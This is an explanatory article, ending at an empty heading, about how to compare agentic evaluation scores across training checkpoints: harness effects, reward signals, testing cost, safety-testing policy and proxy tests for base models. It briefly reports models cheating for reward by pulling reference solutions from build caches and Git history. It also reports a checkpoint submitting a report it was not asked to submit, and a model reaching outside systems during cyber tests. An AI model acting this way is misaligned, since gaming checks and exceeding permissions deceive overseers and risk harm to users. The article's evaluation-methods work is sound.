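# Agentic evaluations during training and how to compare one checkpoint with the next

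## What an agentic score of a checkpoint measures

In an agentic evaluation, a language model works through a task over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a grader scores the result. Developers run these tests on finished models and on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They plot the checkpoints' scores in order and read a rising line as progress.

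An agentic score depends on the evaluation setup as well as the model. The same checkpoint can score higher or lower with a different prompt, a slower machine or a stricter grading script, so scores can change during training even when the model has learned nothing.

### Training and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as answering a question or calling a tool correctly. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

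Real training recipes have more stages than that. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full one for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they could handle. The last three stages were fine-tuning on worked examples, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and the last three stages took about nine of those days.

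A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this sequence. Checkpoints can be close together or far apart. In an experiment on a small OLMo 2 model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used checkpoints from every 5,000 to 10,000 pretraining steps and applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to each, so that only the amount of pretraining differed. *Represented but misread* (2026) used more widely spaced checkpoints, which developers had released after each stage of post-training.

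A checkpoint cannot do anything by itself. Serving software loads it onto GPUs, takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token. Using those probabilities to repair a program takes a lot of other software, all of which affects the score.

### One attempt at a software repair

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a user's report of a bug or a missing feature) with the code change a human programmer made in response. For every task, SWE-bench supplies a Docker image, a packaged file system with the project installed as it was before the human's change. A container started from that image is the environment the agent acts on. Some of the project's tests fail before the human's change is applied and pass afterward.

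The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls, manages its context and determines when to stop. It can be small. In *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, Gulati (2025) counts 100 lines in the core loop of one popular harness. The evaluation framework EvalScope uses a close copy of that harness for a small set of SWE-bench tasks. An attempt at one of these tasks runs roughly as follows.

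The harness fills in two templates, one with general instructions and one with the text of the issue, and sends them to the serving software. The model replies with a bash command, perhaps a search for the function that the issue mentions. The harness extracts the command from the reply, runs it inside the container, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with another command. mini-SWE-agent never trims or rearranges this history, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. The page recommends the harness to people who fine-tune models or train them with reinforcement learning and do not want to overfit to one elaborate scaffold.

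By default, EvalScope limits each task to 250 steps and each command to 60 seconds. It accepts commands as structured function calls, or as plain text from models that cannot produce those. The attempt ends when the model prints a fixed marker followed by its patch, which lists the lines to change. A patch can be as small as the example in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, which changes one line of the mathematics library SymPy to add an error type to a list.

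The grader here is a script that applies the patch to the project in a container and runs the tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a patch must fix the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. The article also distinguishes the trajectory, which is the full record of one attempt, including outputs, tool calls and results, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

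Other graders use a judging model or a human instead of tests, and any kind of grader can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports design flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

Two details of SWE-bench's grading can distort a comparison between checkpoints. SWE-bench counts an attempt that failed for an environment reason, such as a browser that never started, as unresolved or as an error, and keeps it in the total. A team that divides solved tasks by all tasks therefore counts the environment's failure against the model. The grading software also stores results by run name and task, so a team that grades checkpoint 2 under checkpoint 1's run name gets checkpoint 1's results back, even though the patches are different.

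Here, "setup" means everything that affects a score except the weights: the harness, environment, machines, serving software, budgets, tasks and grader. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the harness by six functions: converting raw feedback into observations, assembling the context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, updating memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. This definition excludes the environment and the success criteria, so a team can leave its harness unchanged and still change the test by rebuilding a container or correcting a grading script.

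### Writing the score with two arguments

Models usually choose their next token partly at random, so the same checkpoint may solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. The usual summary is pass@1, the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. For checkpoint $c$ and setup $u$ with $N$ tasks,

$$S(c,u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(c,u),$$

where $p_i(c,u)$ is the probability that the checkpoint solves task $i$ in one attempt under that setup. Nobody observes $p_i$ directly. A test run gives an estimate of $S$, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that such estimates moved by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

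The notation adapts one from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ under harness $H$. Widening $H$ to the whole setup covers cases that a harness label would miss. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader had been rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the tasks and grading, and moved to a less restrictive harness. The weights did not change, and only part of the correction concerned the harness.

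A controlled comparison of checkpoints $c_1$ and $c_2$ holds the setup $u$ fixed and takes $S(c_2,u) - S(c_1,u)$. NVIDIA's *Evaluation*, the documentation for a toolkit that can test local checkpoints, states this rule as varying one thing at a time. A trend line breaks the rule if someone improves the harness partway through the training run.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a team has three checkpoints and two versions of its harness, v1 and v2. Everything else in the setup is constant, and the scores have no random variation.

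| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score under v1 | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Score under v2 | 46 | 50 | 51 |
| Gain from v2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The team tests checkpoints 1 and 2 under v1, then switches to v2 and tests checkpoint 3. The scores are 40, 42 and 51. Somebody could easily credit the new training data for the 9-point jump, but the switch to v2 could have caused some or all of it.

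The 9-point gain from checkpoint 2 under the old harness (42) to checkpoint 3 under v2 (51) can be divided between the harness and the weights in two ways. Suppose the team reruns checkpoint 2 under v2 and it scores 50. The new harness then accounts for 50 − 42 = 8 points and the new weights for 51 − 50 = 1. Suppose the team also runs checkpoint 3 under the old harness and it scores 41. By that comparison, the weights account for 41 − 42 = −1 point and the harness for 51 − 41 = 10. Both calculations add up to 9, but training raises the score in the first and lowers it in the second.

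In symbols, with the harness changed at checkpoint 2:

$$S(3,v2)-S(2,v1) = \underbrace{[S(3,v2)-S(2,v2)]}_{\text{weights: }+1} + \underbrace{[S(2,v2)-S(2,v1)]}_{\text{harness: }+8}$$

and with the harness changed at checkpoint 3:

$$S(3,v2)-S(2,v1) = \underbrace{[S(3,v1)-S(2,v1)]}_{\text{weights: }-1} + \underbrace{[S(3,v2)-S(3,v1)]}_{\text{harness: }+10}$$

Both answers are arithmetically correct. They differ because v2 adds 8 points to checkpoint 2 but 10 to checkpoint 3, which statisticians call an interaction. The 2-point difference between those gains accounts for the gap between +1 and −1. If v2 had added 8 points to both checkpoints, the weights would have contributed the same amount whichever change came first.

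Ordinary differences between harnesses can cause an interaction like this. If v2 allowed more steps per attempt, a checkpoint that had learned to keep working would gain more from it than one that gave up early. A harness change can also favor the weaker checkpoint, since a harness that repairs malformed tool calls should most help a checkpoint that produces many of them. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five released models in four harnesses and found that the interaction can be large enough to reverse their rankings.

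Training between checkpoints 2 and 3 made the model slightly better under v2 (+1 point) and slightly worse under v1 (−1 point). Averaging the two answers gives 0 points to the weights and 9 to the harness, but the average is a convention, and it hides this difference, which a developer would most want to know about. If the team plans to use v2 from now on, +1 is the more useful number, but the two results together should worry it a little if it cares about skills that carry over to any harness.

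Separating the model from the harness is artificial for deployment, because people use the two together. A customer who moves from checkpoint 2 under v1 to checkpoint 3 under v2 gets an agent that scores 9 points higher, and Zhang and colleagues, who argue for disclosing the harness, agree that such gains are real. But the 9 points cannot support a decision about training, such as keeping a data mixture or extending a run, because at most 1 of them came from training.

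The team cannot calculate either split from the plotted scores alone. It needs at least one more measurement, a bridge run, which tests the same checkpoint under both the old and the new setup. A bridge run at checkpoint 2 gives a split of 1 and 8, while one at checkpoint 3 gives −1 and 10. The team needs both runs to complete the two-by-two grid and see the interaction.

### Why single-answer tests suffer less

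The same algebra applies to a test in which the model answers each question once, but the setup has fewer parts to change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The evaluator needs a prompt template, the question and its four options, sampling settings and a way to extract the chosen letter. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature for one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant.

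An agentic test keeps those parts and adds a harness with its tools, a container for every task, and often a test suite or a second model that plays the user. Each has to work throughout the attempt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble.

The parts also affect the model during the attempt. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) contrasts this with static benchmarks, which score the model's output directly, so the machine running the test doesn't affect the result. An agent installs packages, runs programs and reads the output. If a slow machine causes a command to time out, the model receives an error instead of a list of failing tests, so its next step is different and every later step can differ too.

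Suppose an attempt takes 50 steps, any failed step ruins it, and steps fail independently. With 99% reliability per step, about 61% of attempts succeed (0.99 to the 50th power). If a change in the setup lowers that reliability to 98%, about 36% succeed. On a test with a single step, the same change would lower the score by one percentage point. Real agents notice failed commands and try again, so the true loss should be smaller. How much smaller depends partly on the harness. In the failures that Li and colleagues examined, the main factor was usually whether the harness returned the error in a form the model could use.

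## Why and how agents are tested while a model is still training

Developers may run the same agentic test twenty times or more during a single training run, because some decisions can't wait until the run ends. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) says that periodic tests help developers decide whether to continue training, change its configuration or accept a version of the model.

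### Decisions that rest on the scores

The most basic decision is whether to continue a run. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe a scheduler that ends a run after consecutive declines in its test scores, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the machines for another job. Its developers have shown the savings only in simulation. With real agentic tests, a rule like this could also end a healthy run, because a slow machine or a stricter grader can lower several scores in a row.

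Instead of stopping, a team can roll back by reloading an earlier checkpoint and training again from there with something changed. Rolling back requires more than the model's weights. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training one agent on several kinds of task at once. Its checkpoints also hold the optimizer's state (the running averages that help set the size of each weight adjustment), the random-number state and the list of pending tasks.

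Test scores also help a team choose its training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on office tasks alone, and separately on a mix of office, code-repair and terminal tasks. With the same amount of office-task training, the mixed run peaked at 80.3% on Claw-Eval, a benchmark for personal-assistant agents, and the office-only run peaked at 76.5%. Comparing peaks favors the run with noisier scores, so the 3.8-point gap is weaker evidence for mixed training than it looks.

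A model's average score can rise while one of its skills gets worse. The first stage of Maco-RL training raised a Qwen3.5 model's average over five benchmarks from 43.6 to 54.2. But on FeatureBench, where the agent builds new software features, the average share of tests that its code passed fell from 37.9% to 28.6%. That stage included no feature-building tasks. After a second stage that added them, the share was 39.9%. Whether the model got worse on FeatureBench during the first stage depends on the metric, because the number of tasks it solved completely rose from 3 to 6 out of 100.

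Testing during training also helps developers choose the checkpoint to ship, which isn't always the last one. In a 200-step run on the newer Qwen3.8-27B, scores on four benchmarks all ended higher than they began, but each had peaked at step 130 or 150.

A developer's own rules may call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, in hacking for example. The developer then also needs to know whether a model is getting close to that level, and finding out late can be as bad as getting a wrong answer.

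### Why loss and training reward are not enough

At every step, training already produces the loss, which the training algorithm tries to reduce, and, in reinforcement learning, the average reward. Recording these takes almost no extra compute, but neither can replace an agentic test.

Pretraining loss measures how little probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. An agent's success can depend on very few tokens. Suppose a 10,000-token attempt at a software repair fails because of one wrong file name, which takes up five tokens, or 0.05% of the text. Learning to get that name right would turn the failure into a success but barely change the average loss.

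The loss in reinforcement learning is even less informative about success. Maco-RL has the model attempt each task eight times and rates each attempt against the others. With $r_i$ as the reward of attempt $i$ and $m$ as the number of valid attempts, the rating is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets a rating of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure gets −2/7, or about −0.29. If six succeed, each success gets about 0.29 and each failure about −0.86. The eight ratings add up to zero in both cases. They steer the model toward its better attempts, but the loss built from them doesn't show whether the model solves two in eight or six in eight.

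Average reward looks like a better substitute, since it does record how well the model performs on its training tasks. The trouble is that the training software keeps changing which tasks those are. For three of its four task types, Maco-RL sorts tasks by how often the model solves them. In the Qwen3.8 run, it reserved a quarter of the sampling for tasks the model had never solved. The rest went to tasks with at least one success, each with the weight

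$$w(p) = \exp\left[-\frac{(p-0.25)^2}{2(0.25)^2}\right],$$

where $p$ is the success rate in the latest group of eight attempts. The weight is highest at two successes in eight. A task that the model solves eight times out of eight gets about one ninetieth of that weight, so it nearly disappears from training.

A hypothetical pool of 400 tasks shows how this affects the reward. Each success earns 1, each failure earns 0, and the sampler has the exact success rate for every task.

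| | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group A (100 tasks) | 50% | 100% |
| Group B (100 tasks) | 25% | 50% |
| Group C (100 tasks) | 0% | 12.5% |
| Group D (100 tasks) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all 400 tasks | 19% | 41% |
| Average training reward | 26% | 21% |

The model solves more than twice as much as before, but its reward falls by five points. The reward falls because the sampler has almost dropped group A and now gives the most attempts to group C, which the model has only begun to solve. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues warn that Maco-RL's real reward curves may not clearly rise, though they need not fall as in this example. The researchers track gains with fixed sets of benchmark tasks instead.

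A fault can also keep the reward flat. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe this happening with MiniMax-M1, a model whose training and text-generation software computed different probabilities from the same weights. The mismatch stopped the reward from growing until the developers computed the model's output layer at higher numerical precision. Nobody could tell from the reward curve alone whether the cause was this mismatch or a sampler that was choosing harder tasks.

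Rewards also stop being comparable when a team changes how it gives them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that suggests edits as a programmer types in Microsoft's coding assistant. The model's average reward fell from 0.822 to 0.602 between two training stages, when the team changed the mix of tasks and began requiring certain suggestions to be complete. The team cautions against reading the drop as a loss of quality.

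A high reward may not mean much either, since a model can earn it by cheating. In one early Maco-RL run, the model recovered the reference solution from places such as build folders and software caches in 12% of its attempts at feature-building tasks. Those attempts made up 43% of all attempts that earned any reward. Testing on a separate benchmark only partly protects against this. In SWE-bench Verified, models retrieved the human programmer's fix from the project's Git history. Closing such a leak makes the score more accurate, but it also changes the environment partway through the series of checkpoints.

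Other training statistics can mislead in a similar way. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared their sampler with uniform sampling on feature-building tasks. By step 25, uniform sampling had produced a first success on 33 previously unsolved tasks, against 15 for their sampler. A team watching only that count would have preferred uniform sampling, but it scored lower on FeatureBench at all five checkpoints they tested. At the last checkpoint, uniform sampling scored 39.8% and their sampler scored 42.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2.2 to 8.5 points, so the benchmark doesn't establish which sampler is better either.

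Reward is still useful for spotting failures early, because it is available at every training step. When the Maco-RL team trained on one task type at a time instead of mixing them, the reward on office tasks fell to zero at step 25 and tool calls began to fail, so the problem was visible without a benchmark. Some researchers also use training statistics to pick checkpoints. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe a method that ranks checkpoints by their average reward on difficult training examples over a short window, without extra model runs. Only a separate test can establish whether that ranking carries over to new tasks.

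### From saved weights to a decision

Testing starts when the training job saves a snapshot of the weights. Maco-RL saves its snapshots when the job is also sending new weights to the machines that generate practice attempts, so everything in a snapshot belongs to the same point in training. The team may have to change the test before using it on a pretraining checkpoint, because the model hasn't yet learned to follow a harness's instructions.

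Serving software, often a different program from the training software, then loads the snapshot. Maco-RL, for example, uses Megatron for training and vLLM for generation. Training and serving software can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, as MiniMax-M1 reports, so the score depends on the serving software as well as the weights.

Next, the harness starts a container for each task and runs the suite. Maco-RL does this alongside the training job so that the training hardware doesn't sit idle during the evaluation, but the results arrive late. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Maco-RL allows an agent three hours per attempt. The score for step 100 may arrive when training is well past that step, and if the score is poor, the team has to roll back.

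Grading uses the tests or judging models described earlier. It helps to use a different judge for the test than for the training reward. Maco-RL uses a large Qwen model to judge office tasks in training, while a Gemini model judges them in Claw-Eval, so a checkpoint that has learned to score well with the first judge must also score well with the second. The team also needs a rule for attempts in which the environment fails to start. In training, Maco-RL discards these attempts so that the model doesn't learn from them. SWE-bench keeps them in its total, so these failures can lower the test score without affecting the training signal.

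The team then logs the score with the step number, the configuration and the trajectories. Maco-RL doesn't give test results to its task sampler, which chooses what the model practices next. If it did, the test would become part of the training and its scores would no longer be independent evidence.

The stored trajectories can show what an agent did differently when its score changed. In one Claw-Eval task, a user asks for an evaluation of server vendors and forbids purchase orders or direct contact with the vendors. The step-20 checkpoint submitted its report to the company's finance system, reasoning that this was only internal documentation, and scored 0. The step-200 checkpoint recognized that nobody had asked for the submission, saved the report locally and scored 1. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs with an early failure and a late success, so the example doesn't show how common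 this improvement was.

The last step is the decision, for which someone has to at least compare the new score with the earlier ones, check the individual benchmarks as well as the average, and ask whether anything in the setup has changed since the last test.

### How often to test, and on how many tasks

Frequent tests on large suites cost a lot. If a team tests $K$ checkpoints, and benchmark $b$ has $n_b$ tasks with $a_b$ attempts each, the total number of attempts is

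$$K \sum_b n_b a_b.$$

In the Qwen3.8 run, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the starting model and then every tenth step up to step 200, for a total of 21 checkpoints. Each checkpoint attempted 132 Claw-Eval tasks and 89 Terminal-Bench tasks three times, and 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 100 FeatureBench tasks once. This made 1,263 attempts per checkpoint and 26,523 over the run. Training used 256 attempts per step, or 51,200 in total, so testing required about half as many attempts as training. Testing was therefore a large part of the work, although the ratio of attempts doesn't give the ratio of compute, because attempts vary in length and tests involve no weight updates.

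Testing every 20 steps would have saved nearly half of those attempts, but it would have skipped steps 130 and 150, where all the peaks were. Cutting SWE-bench Verified from 500 tasks to 50 would have saved 450 attempts per checkpoint. But for a model that solves about three quarters of the tasks, it would have raised the standard error (the typical random error in a score) from about 2 percentage points to 6. The score on that benchmark rose by only 8.8 points over the whole training run, so most of the changes between consecutive checkpoints would have been hard to detect with 50 tasks.

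The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. For these curves, Maco-RL used only the Claw-Eval tasks that need no Internet access, to keep the evaluation stable, and saved the full set of 161 for the final evaluation. This seems sensible because a website can change between step 10 and step 200, and results are easier to interpret when the tasks stay the same, even if they leave some skills untested.

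Gong and colleagues reduce the amount of testing by doing it in stages. Their model produces its edits in a single response, so this isn't an agentic test, but the method would work for agents too. In the first stage, a judging model marks a checkpoint's output as pass or fail on 19 cases, drawn mostly from failures the team had already seen. The team runs this stage on a checkpoint every 100 training steps. If the checkpoint at step 400 does well, for example, the team may then test every tenth step from 350 to 450. The most promising checkpoints go on to four larger benchmarks, then to trials by colleagues and human raters, and the few that remain go to randomized experiments with real users.

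Over 700 steps, one coarse pass and one finer search of this kind would take 323 cases across 17 checkpoints, compared with 1,330 cases for testing every tenth step from the start. The finer search is useful because nearby checkpoints can score differently. In the two runs that produced the shipped models, scores ranged from 14 to 19 out of 19. The shipped checkpoints, from steps 690 and 590, each had the highest score in their run.

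A difference of one or two cases is weak evidence on a test this small. A checkpoint with an independent 90% chance of passing each case would get a perfect score about one time in seven, and picking the highest of many scores favors lucky checkpoints. The 19 cases were also a poor guide to user behavior. Across the experiments with the later model, the score had rank correlations of only 0.13 and 0.06 with two measures of how much suggested code users accepted and kept. These correlations come from nine experiments, and most checkpoints that did badly on the 19 cases had already been filtered out, which tends to weaken a correlation. Gong and colleagues use the test to reject checkpoints with known faults and judge overall quality in the later stages.

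A team training an agent could copy this arrangement by running a few short, stable tasks at every checkpoint and the full suite at only a handful. The short tasks would show when a model has stopped making valid tool calls, but they would probably miss it getting worse at finishing a three-hour job.

### Software for testing every checkpoint

Ai2, the research institute that develops the Olmo models, makes *olmo-eval* (2026), open software for testing each new checkpoint in the same way, which is a different job from testing a finished model once. Ai2's earlier standard, OLMES, fixed details such as prompt formatting so that scores from different papers would be comparable. *olmo-eval* extends that work to models still in development, including agents that use tools over many turns.

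olmo-eval defines the task separately from the harness. The task contains the questions, the way to build each request and the scoring rule, while the harness contains the tools, containers and any helper models. A developer can run a checkpoint on a question set without tools and then run it again with a search tool by adding one option to the command. This makes it easy to run a controlled comparison of harnesses, but also to change the harness between checkpoints by accident. olmo-eval records the configuration of every run in the same format as the results. Without that record, someone looking at the trend line a month later may not be able to tell which checkpoints had the search tool.

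olmo-eval is also designed to reduce the overhead of each test. Ai2 compares it with Harbor, a framework that runs every test inside a container and that the Maco-RL team used for Terminal-Bench. olmo-eval runs simple question sets directly and starts containers only for benchmarks that need them, such as those that execute code the model wrote. If a benchmark has its own runner, a thin wrapper can convert its results to the common format.

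To compare checkpoints, olmo-eval reports each score with a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the test can reliably distinguish from noise. It also matches the results of two checkpoints question by question. If each solves 60 of 100 tasks, they may have solved the same 60, or the newer checkpoint may fail ten that the older one solved and solve ten others. In the latter case, a developer would want to read the ten failures before discarding the older checkpoint.

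None of this makes the underlying test stable. If a task's container changes, comparing results question by question can help the developer find the affected task, but someone still has to work out that the container was the cause.

### Testing at set points for safety

Ordinary training software gives developers little help with the safety decision. Zhang, Jia and colleagues reviewed 14 reinforcement learning frameworks. By their assessment, 13 have some way to measure capability, five have a way to choose between versions, and none has a way to audit risks. Whether anyone tests a partly trained model for dangerous abilities therefore depends mostly on company policy and regulation.

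*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the typical times for testing as before deployment, during training and after deployment. METR counted twelve such policies at the time, and companies revise them often, so the overview is better evidence that testing during training is an established idea than of what any one company promises today.

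In the European Union, companies can follow a code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. Signatories to the chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), accept that model evaluations "are integral along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm Kennedys summarizes the practical duty as lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points throughout the lifecycle. A timeline from another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, places these lighter tests at an early stage and the full assessment of systemic risks before the model goes on the market. The Copilot team's method is similar, with lighter tests along the way and more demanding ones for a model that is nearly ready.

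Following the code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that a company may show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission will start enforcement on August 2, 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. Its risk assessments apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for risks from models getting around human oversight, to some deployed internally. That scope depends on deployment, so it doesn't by itself require a test at any particular step of training. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the document in May that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond the law. By August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's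 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

That same month, OpenAI delayed a training run to wait for test results. It had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and one of its unreleased models had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run would stay on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the end of the hold to August 28. The testing took place before a large run rather than at a set step within one, but further training still depended on the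 evidence.

A product team that tests too seldom may miss the best checkpoint and ship one that scores a few points lower. The risk for a safety team is finding out that the model crossed a threshold several checkpoints ago, when the agents in its training environments were already running with weaker safeguards than they needed.

The tests need containment, as the incident at OpenAI showed. eWeek reports that the company responded by tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. Those controls are part of the test setup, so tightening them can lower a score even if the model hasn't changed, for example by blocking a package download that a task needs.

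## Testing checkpoints that cannot yet follow instructions

A checkpoint from pretraining usually fails an agentic test before it reaches the difficult part of the task. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but an ordinary harness runs the test as a conversation. The harness marks each turn with a chat template (fixed symbols that show where the user's message ends and the model's begins) and accepts tool calls only in a set format. A model that has never trained on these conventions may describe a command in a sentence instead of issuing it. It may also issue a good command and then make up the output, since output usually comes next in a transcript. It also hasn't learned to submit its work when it finishes.

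*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) reports that base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, score near zero on SWE-bench Verified even with many attempts per task. Scores plotted across checkpoints would stay near zero, then jump when the model was first trained on instructions. Before the jump, one checkpoint might know far more than another about repairing software without scoring noticeably higher.

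Developers can fine-tune every checkpoint before testing it, replace the agentic test with a proxy that a base model can handle, or adapt the harness. Each option makes the scores harder to compare, each time in a different way.

### Fine-tuning every checkpoint first

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses the first approach to study midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. It fine-tunes each midtrained model and its starting checkpoint identically on mostly agentic examples, then tests them in ordinary harnesses. This produces a real success rate on the same scale as a finished model's.

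This fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, though. The short version uses 33 billion tokens and the full version uses 100 billion. Fine-tuning 20 checkpoints with the full version would take 2 trillion tokens, about a third as many as Olmo 3's pretraining used.

The fine-tuning recipe also becomes part of the setup, and the same recipe can help one checkpoint more than another. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples. Qwen3-30B rose from 7.38% to 19.60% on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger Qwen3.5-35B rose only from 34.23% to 37.47%, so the gap shrank from 27 points to 18. Some of that may come from the harness, since the base models ran in an adapted one and the fine-tuned models in an ordinary one. But fine-tuning before every test is still likely to shrink some of the differences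 between a team's checkpoints.

### Using a proxy

Proxy tests need much less compute. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns successful trajectories into test questions. In one type, the model reads the first steps of a software repair and picks the next plan from several options. The wrong options are plans from later in the same trajectory. In another type, the model writes the next command, which has to match the recorded one exactly. Most prompts include three solved examples, so the model can copy the answer format without understanding instructions.

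Base models' APTBench scores correlated strongly with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. Scores on general benchmarks correlated much less strongly. Six models with almost the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The questions also have faults. A command can be correct without matching the recorded one. GLM-4.5 scored 0% on writing the next repair command, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The 0% seems more likely to reflect trouble with the format or the long prompts than a lack of command-line knowledge. Yu and colleagues also audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions and found some where the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only correct one.

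Likelihood proxies don't require the model to write anything. They measure how much probability it gives to text that already exists, often in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_j \log_2 p(t_j \mid t_{1:j-1}),$$

where the $t_j$ are the tokens of the text and $|B|$ is its length in bytes. A lower value means the model gave the text more probability. Dividing by bytes makes the measure comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) applies it to held-out agent trajectories to track progress during training.

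Yu and colleagues score only one step of each trajectory. They replay a successful attempt, run the task's tests after every code change, and find the first action that makes the tests pass. Across ten base models, bits per byte on that action had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the post-trained versions, compared with 0.915 when they averaged over every step. The improvement came from putting two pairs of models in the right order, so it is not strong evidence that scoring one step is better than averaging over all of them.

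Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the likelihood a model assigns to code, rather than to trajectories. Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared three open base models partly by how well they predicted its private codebase, which was unlikely to be in their training data. It ignored agent benchmarks at this stage because reinforcement learning can change agentic abilities so much. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted the code best, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its overall results and its efficiency on the company's infrastructure.

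Cursor also ran an experiment closer to checkpoint testing. It gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss after fine-tuning reached higher reward during reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only three checkpoints and measured training reward rather than an agentic test score.

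Other results are less favorable to likelihood. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* tested the decisive-step scores from Yu and colleagues and found that they improved with midtraining but didn't follow the post-training results closely enough to guide decisions about the recipe. In *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), which covers 100 models on simulated household tasks, average likelihood on reference trajectories was a weak predictor of success. The pattern of which actions a model assigned high likelihood in which situations predicted success well. These findings can all be true. Ten public base models from different companies vary a lot, so ranking them is easier than ranking two versions of one recipe, as a developer comparing checkpoints has to do.

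*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts agentic scores from 100 questions taken from ordinary benchmarks, using a regression fitted to released models with known scores on both kinds of test. When the regression was tested on each of 14 models after being fitted to the other 13, its predictions for SWE-bench Verified were off by 2.09 points on average and put 78.5% of pairs in the right order. This cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

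Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor training checkpoints, but their experiments cover only released models. Of the 100 questions PACE selected to predict SWE-bench Verified, a text-only benchmark, 65 test multimodal understanding. Those questions happen to separate the 14 released models well, but a checkpoint could get much better at fixing Python code without improving on visual puzzles, and PACE might miss the gain. Song and colleagues also warn that errors may grow for models unlike those used for calibration, and a half-trained base model is very unlike them.

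Proxies are easy to keep constant because most need no containers or live tools. They can't measure what the checkpoint would do after its own mistake, because it never takes an action that changes anything.

### Adapting the harness

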